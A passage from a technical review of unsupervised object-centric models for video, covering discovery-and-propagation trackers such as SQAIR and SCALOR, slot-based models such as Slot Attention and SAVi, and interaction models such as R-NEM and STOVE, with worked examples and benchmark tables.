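Kosiorek and colleagues also trained SQAIR on DukeMTMC, a collection of video from fixed surveillance cameras. To simplify the footage, they subtracted the background with a standard algorithm, converted the result to greyscale, inverted it and cut it into random windows of 64 by 64 pixels. Each clip had five frames, with at most three people in any frame. They also changed the shape of the glimpse to 28 by 12 pixels to suit a standing person.

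SQAIR's reconstructions followed the walkers, but its counting accuracy on the validation clips was only 0.5712. Kosiorek and colleagues describe the detection and tracking as reliable, which is hard to reconcile with a wrong count in more than four frames out of ten. They attribute most of the false and repeated detections to the background subtraction, which left noise behind and sometimes removed part of a person. Accuracy rose with the size of the training set, which had only 3,150 clips, so more data might have helped. The test shows that the method can learn from real silhouettes, but it provides little evidence about ordinary video, because SQAIR has no latent for a background and never had to separate people from one.

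### From a queue to a grid

SQAIR discovers and propagates objects one at a time, so its processing time per frame grows with the number of objects. Its accuracy also falls as the number of objects grows. In *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking*, Crawford and Pineau (2019) attributed the lower accuracy to the discovery network, which compresses the entire frame into one code before detecting any objects. Detection is easier within a small region, and SPAIR, their model of still images, already used a grid of detectors that each covered one such region.

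*SCALOR* (Jiang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to video. Its grid has 8 by 8 cells in the tests with synthetic shapes, and each cell can propose one new object per frame. The proposals depend on the current and earlier frames and on a mask of the areas that propagated objects already cover. All cells run in parallel, and so do the trackers. Each tracker is a small recurrent network that follows one object, using a window around the object's last position. To track objects in parallel, SCALOR drops SQAIR's relation network, so its trackers do not share information. It adds a depth variable, which determines which of two overlapping objects is in front, and a separate latent for the background.

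### Propagation collapse

Stronger object discovery made an old failure more common. In what Jiang and colleagues call propagation collapse, the model discovers every object anew in each frame instead of carrying any over from the previous one. Its reconstructions can look excellent even though it no longer tracks objects.

The KL penalty should discourage this, since it is much larger for rediscovering a digit than for propagating one. But propagation reduces the penalty only after it has learned to predict well, and it has a harder task than discovery, because a tracker must find its own object among many similar ones while a grid cell only has to describe the object at its location. Early in training, discovery therefore gives the more accurate latents, and the decoder renders latents from either source equally well. Crawford and Pineau ran into the same problem and explain that a model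 does not recover from it because once discovery handles every object, propagation gets no more training and cannot improve. SQAIR's discovery network was slow, which partly protected the model by leaving something for propagation to explain.

Jiang and colleagues used two remedies. They set SCALOR's initial parameters so that propagation is likely at the start of training, and they added a rule that rejects redundant proposals. For each proposed object, SCALOR computes

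δ = (area of the proposal's mask that propagated objects already cover) / (total area of the proposal's mask)

and keeps the proposal only if δ is below a threshold τ. Suppose a cell proposes the 3 again with a mask of 80 pixels, and the propagated 3 already covers 60 of them. Then δ is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the proposal. The rule assumes that two objects can't be in the same place. This has a price when one object appears in front of another, because SCALOR may reject the newcomer until enough of it has moved clear.

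The researchers ran an ablation on clips with 6 to 36 moving shapes to separate the effect of the rejection rule from that of the trackers' local windows. They measured the propagation rate, which reflects how long objects survive through propagation and should be close to 1 on these clips.

| Version of SCALOR | Propagation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Neither local windows nor rejection | Fell to 30% early on and kept falling |
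| Local windows only | Rose to 95%, with some objects still rediscovered |
| Rejection only | Converged to 100% |

Using both gave more accurate bounding boxes than rejection alone. The ablation is convincing evidence that the rule prevents collapse, but weaker evidence of good tracking, since a latent can persist for ten frames while switching between objects.

### How many objects SCALOR can follow

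For that, Jiang and colleagues used multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA). This score starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false detections and identity switches, each as a share of the true objects. On simple moving shapes in a window of 64 by 64 pixels, the results were:

| Shapes in view, on average | SCALOR | SQAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| 8 | 92.5% | 20.2% |
| 20 | 93.5% | did not work |
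| 55 | 92.8% | did not work |
| 90 | 84.6% | did not work |

SQAIR's tracking score collapsed with eight shapes, partly because it found only 64% of them. Missed shapes and a few false detections account for about 38 points of the loss. By the usual formula for the score, the remaining 42 or so must come from identity switches. With three shapes, the same calculation leaves less than 2 points for switches. SQAIR's method for preventing identity switches therefore seems to have worked with a few objects but failed with many.

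SCALOR's evaluation used a lenient standard, counting a predicted object as a match if it lay within twice the object's size of the true position. In a window with 90 shapes, several neighbours may be that close, so a swap between them could leave the score unchanged. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) later included SCALOR in a broader comparison of unsupervised trackers.

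Jiang and colleagues also trained SCALOR on surveillance video of the crowd in New York's Grand Central Station, with the background left in. They cut the picture into eight parts, resized each to 128 by 128 pixels and used only every seventh frame, because people moved little between consecutive frames. SCALOR separated the walkers from the floor and produced plausible paths for tens of people at once, a large step beyond SQAIR's three silhouettes. But no ground-truth trajectories were available at the time, so the only evidence for tracking is example clips.

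### SILOT's parallel design

Crawford and Pineau developed a similar model, SILOT, at the same time. It also has a grid of detectors and updates all tracked objects in parallel, but it has no rejection rule. Instead, each detector receives a summary of the propagated objects near its cell, with closer ones weighted more heavily, and must learn not to detect them again. Tracked objects receive the same kind of summary of their neighbours, so SILOT keeps some of the coordination that SCALOR lost.

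SILOT uses discovery dropout to counter propagation collapse. During training, it turns off the whole discovery module with probability one half in each frame after the first. When discovery is off, any object the model has not carried forward is missing from the reconstruction, which pushes the model to learn propagation. As in SPAIR, an object's presence can take any value between 0 and 1. Propagation multiplies the previous value by a number below 1, so it can never increase an object's presence.

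In clips of up to 12 small digits, SILOT tracked far better than SQAIR, even when SQAIR had a similar convolutional network for reading the frame. Crawford and Pineau had to tell SQAIR how many digits there were when there were seven or more. After training on 60-by-60 crops of videos with at most ten shapes, SILOT also performed reasonably on full 96-by-96 frames with up to 35 shapes. On Atari games, it reached a MOTA of 89% for Space Invaders and 67% for Asteroids. These scores are stricter than SCALOR's because a predicted box had to overlap the true one substantially to count as a match. However, SILOT has no background model, and the reference labels for the games came from an algorithm that groups touching pixels of the same colour.

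### What discovery and propagation buy, and what they cost

An explicit record of which objects exist lets the number of latents follow the number of objects, within limits. It also makes the result easy to read. Jiang and colleagues plotted a pedestrian's path through Grand Central Station just by joining the position variables of one latent across frames. The presence variables give the frame in which a person entered or left. A program that uses the model needs no extra network to recover paths, entries or exits.

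The yes-or-no presence variables are the main technical difficulty. Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, trained AIR with VIMCO and with an alternative that gives the encoder its own objective. Training with VIMCO was more variable, and extra samples helped only up to about ten, while the alternative kept improving. Extra samples tighten VIMCO's bound, which can harm the encoder by weakening its gradient relative to the noise. Letting presence take any value between 0 and 1 avoids the problem but suits AIR and SQAIR badly. With a presence of 0.3, the model would have to both stop and look for another object, then weight the results.

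A grid makes it practical to replace discrete presence variables with smooth approximations, since every cell computes a proposal anyway. SCALOR and SILOT both do this and train without VIMCO. But in SILOT, an object with a presence near zero still takes up memory. With a 4-by-4 grid, 128 objects would accumulate over eight frames, so SILOT keeps only the K objects with the highest presence. Crawford and Pineau set K about 25% above the largest number of objects they expect, so choosing K requires knowing roughly how crowded the scene will be.

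SCALOR depends on more such settings. For Grand Central Station, Jiang and colleagues restricted objects to widths of 5.2 to 11.7 pixels and heights of 12 to 28.8 pixels. They also lowered the prior probability of a new object in each cell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. These choices build in considerable information about how pedestrians look from that camera. In footage with both people and buses, the same size range would prevent the model from representing a bus as one object.

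The grid also limits how many objects can enter at once. With 64 cells and about 90 shapes in view, SCALOR could find at most 64 in the first frame and had to pick up the rest in the next. Discovery of tightly packed objects was delayed in the same way, even when cells elsewhere were empty. Forecasting adds another difficulty because the model must generate any new objects itself. When Jiang and colleagues had SCALOR continue its synthetic clips, they manually switched discovery off, so nothing new could enter. For the station footage, they used a different presence prior, chosen so that new pedestrians would appear.

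## Slots: letting parts of the image compete for a fixed set of vectors

AIR, SQAIR and SCALOR each draw an object inside a rectangular window, which suits a digit but not a robot arm or a patch of floor. A second family of models instead represents objects with slots, a fixed number of interchangeable vectors. The decoder turns each slot into a full-sized picture and a mask of any shape that gives the slot's share of every pixel. A slot has no separate variables for position, size or presence.

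### Pixels as a mixture

The approach grew out of clustering. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Neural Expectation Maximization*, assumed that exactly one of K components produced each pixel, without knowing which one. The probability of an image is then

p(x) = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ p(xᵢ|ψᵢₖ)

where i runs over pixels, πₖ is the prior share of component k, and ψᵢₖ is that component's prediction for pixel i, which a network decodes from the component's vector. Their method, N-EM, alternates between two steps. It works out how likely each component is to have produced each pixel, then adjusts each vector to predict its own pixels better. On clips of three drifting shapes, a recurrent version trained to predict the next frame grouped the pixels almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 where 1 is a perfect match. As *Spatial Mixture Models with Learnable Deep Priors for Perceptual Grouping* (2019)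 points out, πₖ is the same at every pixel. N-EM therefore has no learned mask, and the grouping depends entirely on which component predicts a pixel's brightness best.

*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) introduced IODINE, which replaces πₖ with a mask that the decoder computes from each slot. IODINE keeps a prior over slots and trains on the ELBO. Inference is harder than in an ordinary variational autoencoder, because once one slot explains a pixel, the others no longer have to. IODINE therefore starts from a guess, decodes it, and passes the errors and the gradient of the ELBO to a network that refines the guess. It repeats this several times. Its masks reached an FG-ARI of 0.99 on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids. FG-ARI measures how well predicted masks group the pixels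 of foreground objects, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On photographs from ImageNet, IODINE mostly grouped regions of similar colour.

MONet, which Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, introduced, produces its masks one after another. It keeps a "scope", the fraction of each pixel that still needs explaining, which starts at 1 everywhere. At step k a network outputs a fraction αₖ for each pixel, and

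mₖ = sₖ₋₁ αₖ, sₖ = sₖ₋₁ (1 − αₖ)

where m is the mask and s the scope. The last mask takes whatever is left, and one variational autoencoder encodes and redraws each masked region in turn. Burgess and colleagues checked that a sensible division pays off by giving the autoencoder fixed masks. The true masks of the scene's parts led to much better reconstructions than a single mask for the entire image, at a similar KL penalty. Masks from a different scene did worse than either. When MONet learned its own masks, it separated the objects and the floor but put the wall and the sky into one slot.

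### Slot Attention

MONet runs once per slot, and IODINE decodes the whole image in every round of refinement. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to infer the slots with less computation, and most later models in this family use it. An encoder first turns the image into N feature vectors, each describing a small region and its location. The K slots start as random draws from one learned Gaussian. Each round of Slot Attention has three steps.

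1. Score every feature against every slot, and normalise the scores over the slots: Mᵢⱼ = k(featureᵢ) · q(slotⱼ) / √D, and attnᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where l runs over the slots.
2. For each slot, take the weighted mean of the features: updateⱼ = Σᵢ attnᵢⱼ v(featureᵢ) / Σᵢ attnᵢⱼ.
3. Combine the old slot with its update: slotⱼ ← GRU(slotⱼ, updateⱼ).

Here k, q and v are learned linear maps into D dimensions, and the GRU is a small recurrent network that all slots share. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. Slots compete in the sense that their shares of any one feature add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if the others' total share shrinks.

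Suppose an image of the digits 3 and 7 gives four features, each a single number: 2 and 1.5 from the 3, and −1.5 and −2 from the 7. Two slots start at 0.4 and 0.1. The example omits the learned maps and the GRU to keep the arithmetic simple, so a score is feature times slot, and each slot's new value is the weighted mean of the features. For the feature 2, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so slot 1 gets a share of 0.65 and slot 2 gets 0.35.

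| Round | Slot 1's share of 2 | Of 1.5 | Of −1.5 | Of −2 | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.17 | −1.17 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.69 | −1.69 |

Both slots started on the 3's side of zero, yet slot 2 ended up with the 7, because only the difference between the slots affects the shares. Ordinary attention normalises over the features instead, so each slot would move independently. After three rounds the slots would be at 1.84 and 1.65, and neither would describe the 7. When Locatello and colleagues normalised over the features in the full model, its performance fell significantly. The slots start at random values because two slots with exactly the same value would each take half of every feature and never separate.

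The learned parts matter too. A version stripped down much like the example scored 0.76 on CLEVR6, against 0.99 for the full module.

Locatello and colleagues trained the module by decoding each slot separately, blending the resulting images using the masks, and minimising the squared error against the original image. Training on CLEVR6 took about 24 hours, compared with about seven days for IODINE on the same kind of hardware. But while the trained network can reconstruct an image from its slots, it has no distribution from which to sample a new one, because the objective has no prior over slots and no KL penalty, and the Gaussian that supplies the slots' starting values is not a model of scenes.

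### Starting each frame from the last

Slot Attention starts its slots at random, so when it runs separately on each frame of a clip, the same object can end up in a different slot from one frame to the next. For video, FG-ARI treats an object's pixels throughout the clip as one group, so the score drops when objects switch slots. On CATER, a set of clips of simple moving solids, frame-by-frame Slot Attention scored only 0.07.

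Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, fixed this with SAVi, which alternates between correcting and predicting:

corrected slotsₜ = SlotAttention(featuresₜ, predicted slotsₜ)

predicted slotsₜ₊₁ = Transformer(corrected slotsₜ)

A slot that described the 3 in one frame starts the next frame close to the 3's features, so it is likely to score higher for them than the other slots. The transformer also lets slots exchange information, which could help when objects collide. SAVi scored 0.93 on CATER without any hints about where the objects were.

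SAVi carries every slot over to every frame and has no counterpart to SQAIR's discovery step, so a new object must be assigned to a spare slot. Its predictor also has a simpler function than SQAIR's prior. SAVi decodes the slots only after the correction, so the predictor only has to provide a good starting point for a frame that the encoder is about to process. It is never trained to forecast several frames without seeing them, as later models such as SlotFormer are.

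### Why the early video models needed hints

The solids in CATER have plain surfaces. Kipf and colleagues also tested on MOVi++, in which scanned household objects move in front of photographs. SCALOR scored 0.81 on a simpler version of these clips but 0.23 on MOVi++. SAVi also failed on MOVi++ when it had to reconstruct the pixels. Its slots settled on fixed rectangles or stripes of the image instead of objects. This may be because squared pixel error falls about as much when a slot paints the average colour of a region as when it follows a patterned object.

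Kipf and colleagues trained SAVi to predict optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between frames. A shoe sliding to the left has nearly uniform flow, however complicated its pattern. They also set the initial slots from hints about the objects in the first frame. A single point at the centre of each object was enough, and errors of up to about 20% of an object's size did little harm. With both changes, SAVi scored 0.78. Without flow it failed to learn meaningful objects, and without hints its score dropped considerably. Clustering the flow map directly scored 0.33, so the network did more than copy a division already present in the flow.

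The hints also determined what counted as one object. SAVi tracked a pair of toy fists with one slot when given a single box around both, and with two slots when given a box for each. This control is useful, but a person or another system has to supply the boxes.

Flow can't reveal a parked car in front of a still camera, because nothing moves. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) therefore added depth, the distance from the camera to each pixel, along with a stronger encoder and more varied training crops. Depth separates a stationary object from the wall behind it, and it doesn't become harder to predict when the camera moves. On synthetic clips in which most objects rest on the ground, FG-ARI rose from 0.60 to 0.86.

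SAVi++ was then trained on driving footage from Waymo, using only the scattered depth readings of the cars' laser sensors as a target. It was the first model of its kind to segment complex objects in real video without training on labelled masks, though it still received a box for each object in the first frame. Over ten frames, the centres of its masks were off by an average of 4.4% of the largest possible distance, only slightly better than the 5.0% error from leaving the first-frame boxes where they were. A supervised model was off by 1.1%. The masks did follow objects, but ten frames at five frames per second is too short a test to show much about tracking.

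SAVi++ keeps less of the generative model than SAVi does. SAVi can reconstruct frames on simple data, but the versions that succeed on realistic scenes predict maps of motion or depth instead. A person could use such a map to spot a misplaced car, but not to tell its colour.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Flow and depth need an extra sensor or an estimator. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which needs neither. Its reconstruction targets are features from networks such as DINO, which learn from large image collections without labels. These networks assign a feature vector to each image patch, and patches on the same object tend to have related vectors. DINOSAUR runs Slot Attention on the features and trains a decoder to reconstruct them from the slots. The features depend much less on lighting and fine texture than pixels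 do, so the slots are more likely to follow whole objects. DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised object-centric model to scale to COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs.

*Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) extended the method to video. Its model, VideoSAUR, reconstructs the current features and also predicts how similar each patch's features will be to those of the patches in a later frame. If a dog runs to the right, the patches on the dog all match the same area further right, so a slot that covers the dog makes the prediction easier. This second task brings motion back into the training signal without a flow map, and it considerably improved results on real YouTube clips.

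These decoders output a grid of feature vectors, so producing a picture takes another decoder, and the features may not contain everything it needs. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) found that DINO features work well for retrieving objects of the same shape and size, but less well for matching material and colour. Training a slot only to reproduce these features does little to make it store the difference between a red cup and a blue one. The pretrained network also influences what counts as an object, so the training clips alone no longer determine how a scene is divided. STEVE and SlotDiffusion instead keep images as the output and use more powerful decoders to draw them.

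### Contrasting slots across frames

In SQAIR, the KL penalty discourages two latents from swapping objects. Slot models trained on reconstruction alone have no such term. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) supplied a replacement, in a method called SlotContrast. Its extra loss pulls each slot towards the same slot in the next frame and pushes it away from the others. A standard loss of this type is

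Lᵢ = −log { exp(sim(sᵢ,ₜ₋₁, sᵢ,ₜ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(sᵢ,ₜ₋₁, sₖ,ₜ)/τ) }

where sim measures the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and k runs over the slots in the new frame. Suppose τ is 0.1, and a slot describing the 3 has a similarity of 0.9 to the 3's slot in the next frame and 0.2 to the 7's. If the slots keep their objects, the loss is about 0.001. If they swap, it is about 7.

The loss also discourages two slots from sharing one object, because their vectors would then be too similar. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. VideoSAUR spread the objects over several slots and mixed them with the background, while SlotContrast gave the agent, the block and the goal one slot each.

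SlotContrast is no more complete as a generative model than VideoSAUR. Its loss trains slots to stay recognisable over time, which is weaker than assigning probabilities to where an object might go next. The loss could even make a slot describe its object less accurately when the object changes quickly, since the slot should then change too.

### Slots that leave out position

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, argue that the difficulty of keeping slots consistent across frames comes mainly from the decoder. The usual decoders receive only the slots, so each slot has to store its object's exact location. To test this, they computed slots from one frame and kept them fixed for the next 36. The overlap between predicted and true masks fell by 19.5% and 14.7% with two common decoders, but by only 1.4% with a transformer decoder that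 also receives features of the current frame. With that decoder, a slot works like a search query for, say, "dog", and the decoder finds the matching patches wherever the dog has moved.

Their model, SemanticSlots, trains on single images and needs no predictor or loss across frames. On YouTube-VIS, a set of varied natural videos, it scored 0.87 on ARI with the background included, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier method. Part of the gap arises because SemanticSlots leaves some slots unused and so splits the background into fewer pieces. On foreground pixels alone, it still led by a wide margin, 0.78 to 0.61. However, when Sabri and colleagues gave VideoSAUR the same kind of decoder, it scored 0.81 with the background included. Most of the gain therefore comes from the decoder rather than from dropping the predictor and the loss across frames.

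The design behind this success is poorly suited to simulation. SemanticSlots takes its masks from the decoder's attention and discards the reconstructed features after training. When forecasting, a model has no future frame in which to search for the dog, so it would have to generate that frame's features from slots that, by design, hold little information about where the dog is. Sabri and colleagues also note that the model can confuse identical objects, as one would expect if location no longer distinguishes them.

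### Too many slots or too few

The number of slots, K, must be chosen before training. Too small a value can cause lasting errors. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE with three or five slots on scenes of up to six objects, it learned to put several objects into one slot, and adding slots afterwards did not correct this. Too large a value is less of a problem in simple scenes. N-EM did slightly better on three shapes with five components than with three, and Slot Attention lost only a little accuracy when trained with 11 slots on CLEVR6. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a rough upper limit on the number of objects is enough. Extra slots cause more trouble in natural video, where they can split the background or a large object into pieces.

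Several methods loosen the limit. Slot Attention can run with more slots after training, since it draws all its initial slots from the same Gaussian. *Self-supervised Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2023) presents SOLV, which prunes surplus slots, and *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed number from Slot Attention. SemanticSlots leaves slots idle without a special mechanism, although it can still use at most K.

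In a long video, slots can also be reused. Elsayed and colleagues observed that SAVi++ followed cars until they left the frame, and that the freed slots then tended to attach to new objects. K then limits how many objects can be in view at once, which is much better than limiting the total number in the video. But the same slot now describes two different objects at different times, and nothing in the model marks the change. Elsayed and colleagues suggest adding an explicit presence variable, as SQAIR has.

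### Splits, merges and unlucky seeds

Some images can be divided into objects in several equally valid ways. Greff and colleagues showed IODINE an arrangement of Tetris-like blocks with three such divisions, and repeated runs of the same trained model produced different ones. They consider this a strength, since a single fixed answer would hide the ambiguity. In a video, though, the division must stay the same from frame to frame, and SAVi's first-frame boxes are one way to specify it.

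Feature targets change which mistakes are likely. Two dogs side by side have similar DINO features, so a model may group them together even if their colours differ. SOLV found that motion is especially helpful for separating objects of the same kind, so VideoSAUR's loss has an advantage over training on still images.

Results also depend on the random seed. In one of five runs on a set of Tetris-like images, Slot Attention divided every picture into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the reported average. They note that such a failure is easy to spot from its high reconstruction error, and that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training helps prevent it. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) tried to make the module more stable by refining the attention scores before normalisation and adding a network that predicts points for the slots.

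Larger models also give different results from one training run to the next. Over five runs of SAVi on the clips with mostly stationary objects, the average overlap with the true masks was 0.23 with a standard error of 0.075, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 between runs. SemanticSlots varied by only 0.003 on YouTube-VIS, but by 0.085 on the same type of synthetic clips. Results from a single training run are therefore weak evidence about any of these methods.

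### What a slot stands for

Locatello and colleagues state that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se". The same three steps can cluster objects, colours or regions of the picture, depending on the training task. As is often pointed out, no method could decide whether a car and its wheels are one object or five without being told the purpose, because the answer depends on what someone wants to do with them. But that ambiguity doesn't justify splitting an image into stripes, or putting half a block and some of the table in one slot.

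Slots also make an object's position harder to read and change than it is in the models with windows. SCALOR's position variables gave a pedestrian's path directly, but Elsayed and colleagues had to train another network to read bounding boxes from SAVi++'s slots. Each slot mixes position with everything else it encodes, so there is no single number a program could change to move one car two metres to the left.

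## Predicting motion and interaction

SAVi corrects its slots with every new frame. During a rollout there are no new frames, so the dynamics module has to predict every later state without correction. Designs differ mainly in how much information about the other objects they use to predict each object's state.

### A collision by hand

The simplest design runs a separate recurrent network for each object and gives it no information about the other objects. Suppose two balls of equal mass, each with a radius of 0.05, lie on a line across a picture of width 1. Ball A starts at 0.20 and moves right by 0.04 per frame, while ball B rests at 0.50. They touch after five frames, when their centres are 0.10 apart. In a head-on elastic collision, balls of equal mass swap velocities, so A stops and B moves right at 0.04 per frame.

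| Frame | A, true | B, true | A, predicted alone | B, predicted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The independent predictor moves A straight through B. A larger network would not help, because A's history up to contact is the same whether or not B is present, so no function of that history can return 0.40 when B is there and 0.60 when it isn't. If B is present in half the training clips, a network trained on squared error will predict the average, in which A slows to 0.02 per frame, and this is wrong in both cases.

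This error appears only in the rollout, not in reconstructions, because the encoder moves A back to its true position with each real frame.

### One message for every pair

Van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization*, compared the two designs directly. Their starting point was the recurrent version of N-EM, which updates each object's vector from that vector's own past and the pixels assigned to it. Their model, R-NEM, adds a term for the other objects:

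Eₖ = Σᵢ αₖᵢ eₖᵢ

The sum runs over every object i other than k. One small network takes the pair and returns eₖᵢ, the effect of i on k, and another returns αₖᵢ, a weight between 0 and 1 for whether the two are interacting. In the example, eₖᵢ could be the velocity of i minus that of k, with αₖᵢ equal to 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. A then receives −0.04 and stops, and B receives +0.04 and moves off. If A had twice B's mass, A would keep a third of its initial speed and B would leave at four thirds of A's initial speed, so the network needs the properties of both balls. The same networks handle every pair, so extra balls need no extra parameters.

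Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained R-NEM on clips of four balls whose masses depended on their sizes. R-NEM predicted the next frame better than the version without interactions, including when scored only on colliding balls. The weights α rose above zero when balls collided, although nobody had labelled the collisions. With six to eight balls, R-NEM still predicted much better than an ordinary recurrent network with gated memory, which had apparently learned a solution specific to four. Removing α made no difference with four balls but worsened predictions with more, probably because an unweighted sum grows with the number of terms.

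When R-NEM continued a clip for ten frames without input, most of its simulations were accurate. Its frequent failures occurred when one vector described two balls, because this error in dividing the picture led to errors in the predicted physics. In another test, an invisible curtain covered part of the scene. In one clip, a ball collided while fully hidden, and R-NEM correctly predicted that it would come out at the bottom of the curtain instead of the left side.

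Stanić and Schmidhuber's R-SQAIR adds a relational module to SQAIR's propagation step. On four-ball clips, R-NEM's interaction function raised the average log-likelihood from 399.5 to 429.2, and a module that uses attention between memory slots raised it to 457.3. On colliding balls alone, SQAIR scored 0.21, and the two modules raised this to 1.95 and 3.62 respectively. R-NEM's function added only 9,389 parameters to SQAIR's 2.7 million, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement. On clips with six to eight balls, either module improved the collision score from −164 to about −97. These figures come from sampling only the last frame of each clip from the propagation prior, so they show that R-SQAIR is better at predicting one step ahead but don't cover long rollouts.

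*Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2019) introduces OP3, a model for robot planning that also takes the agent's actions into account. For each object, OP3 uses the same function, which takes that object's latents, the other objects' latents and the action, and returns a distribution over the object's next latents. It infers the latents by iterative refinement, much as IODINE does, and trains everything on one ELBO. Veerapaneni and colleagues contrast OP3 with COBRA, which ignores interactions, and with C-SWM, which predicts object latents without generating frames. C-SWM's encoder also ties each object to a fixed position in its output. The researchers argue that such an encoder has to relearn the same object for each output position, whereas OP3's weights work for any number of objects.

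### STOVE: using the physics to find the objects

Kossen and colleagues gave their video model, STOVE, an explicit physical state. Each object has 18 numbers: two each for position, size and velocity, and 12 unassigned ones for anything else that affects its motion. The dynamics module computes

ẑᵒₜ₊₁ = f( g(zᵒₜ) + Σ α(zᵒₜ, zᵖₜ) h(zᵒₜ, zᵖₜ) )

where o is the object in question, the sum runs over every other object p, and f, g, h and α are small networks. The term g covers what the object would do alone, such as keep moving or bounce off a wall. The pairwise part has the same form as R-NEM's. STOVE holds sizes constant, and the result is the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed spread.

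In SQAIR, a separate network has to combine the past with the current frame, and it must learn for itself how things move. STOVE reuses the dynamics module for this. For each object it has two estimates of the current position: one from the dynamics module, with mean μ_d and spread σ_d, and one from a detector that looks at the frame, with mean μ_i and spread σ_i. It multiplies the two Gaussians and rescales the result, which gives another Gaussian:

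μ = (σ_d² μ_i + σ_i² μ_d) / (σ_d² + σ_i²), 1/σ² = 1/σ_d² + 1/σ_i²

Suppose the dynamics module puts a ball at 0.48 with a spread of 0.03, and the detector puts it at 0.54 with a spread of 0.06. The combined estimate is 0.492, with a spread of 0.027. It lies nearer to the dynamics prediction because that was the more certain of the two, and it is more certain than either. (For this step STOVE predicts the spread of the dynamics estimate separately, so the balance can shift from frame to frame.)

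The trick also sends the training signal from the image through the dynamics module, so a bad motion prediction directly worsens the fit to the current frame. It saves time too, because it needs fewer sequential steps. For eight frames and three balls, SQAIR takes 24 steps because it goes through the objects in each frame one by one, while STOVE takes 11 because it can run its detector on all frames at once and its dynamics on all objects at once. When Kossen and colleagues trained a separate dynamics network for inference instead of sharing one, the position error on billiards rose from 0.418 to 0.458. Dropping the explicit velocities had about the same effect.

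### Billiards, gravity and energy

STOVE was trained on eight-frame clips from 1,000 videos, each showing three identical balls. In one set of videos the balls bounce off each other and the walls, and in the other they attract one another. The model then received eight frames of a new video and predicted the next 92. The table also includes DDPAE, another video model descended from AIR. The linear baseline continues each ball in a straight line from STOVE's estimate of its state, and the supervised baseline is STOVE's dynamics module trained on true positions and velocities.

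| Position error, summed over the first ten predicted frames | Billiards | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| STOVE | 0.418 | 0.142 |
| DDPAE | 0.482 | 0.298 |
| SQAIR | 0.804 | 0.194 |
| Linear | 1.348 | 0.493 |
| Supervised | 0.232 | 0.013 |

Over these ten frames, STOVE's error is nearly twice the supervised model's on billiards and eleven times as large on gravity, although Kossen and colleagues describe the two models as almost indistinguishable on billiards. Reading a ball's state from pixels evidently still makes predictions a good deal less accurate.

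Position error stops being useful later in a rollout. Billiards is chaotic, so nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different ones, and even a model with perfect physics would diverge from the true paths. Kossen and colleagues therefore measured total kinetic energy, which elastic collisions conserve. In rollouts from SQAIR and DDPAE, the energy became incorrect in under 100 frames, and balls teleported, stopped or overlapped. STOVE's energy stayed constant for at least 100,000 steps.

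STOVE had learned what speeds billiard balls usually have, not that a system keeps whatever energy it starts with. Every training video had the same total energy. Given videos with other energies, STOVE inferred the energy fairly well from the observed frames, but its predictions drifted to the training value within about ten frames. A version trained on varied energies did better, but over about 500 frames it also drifted to a constant, wrong value.

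### More balls, depth and walls

STOVE requires the number of objects as input and does not handle one ball passing in front of another well. SCALOR handles both problems but does not model interactions. *Improving Generative Imagination in Object-Centric World Models* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches in G-SWM. This model keeps SCALOR's grid, depth variables and background, and adds a pairwise interaction term that takes depth into account. It also encodes a crop of the background around each object, so that a wall can influence the object's motion.

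Lin and colleagues tested the models on four kinds of ball video. In the first, the balls collide, and in the second, they pass in front of one another. The third has three red balls in front of three blue ones, and only balls of the same colour collide. The fourth has eight balls of each colour. Each model received 10 frames and predicted the next 90.

| Position error, summed over the first ten predicted frames | G-SWM | SCALOR | STOVE |
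|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.242 | 1.004 | 0.411 |
| Occlusion only | 0.072 | 0.272 | 0.387 |
| Two layers | 0.212 | 1.012 | failed |
| Two layers, 16 balls | 0.535 | 1.208 | failed |

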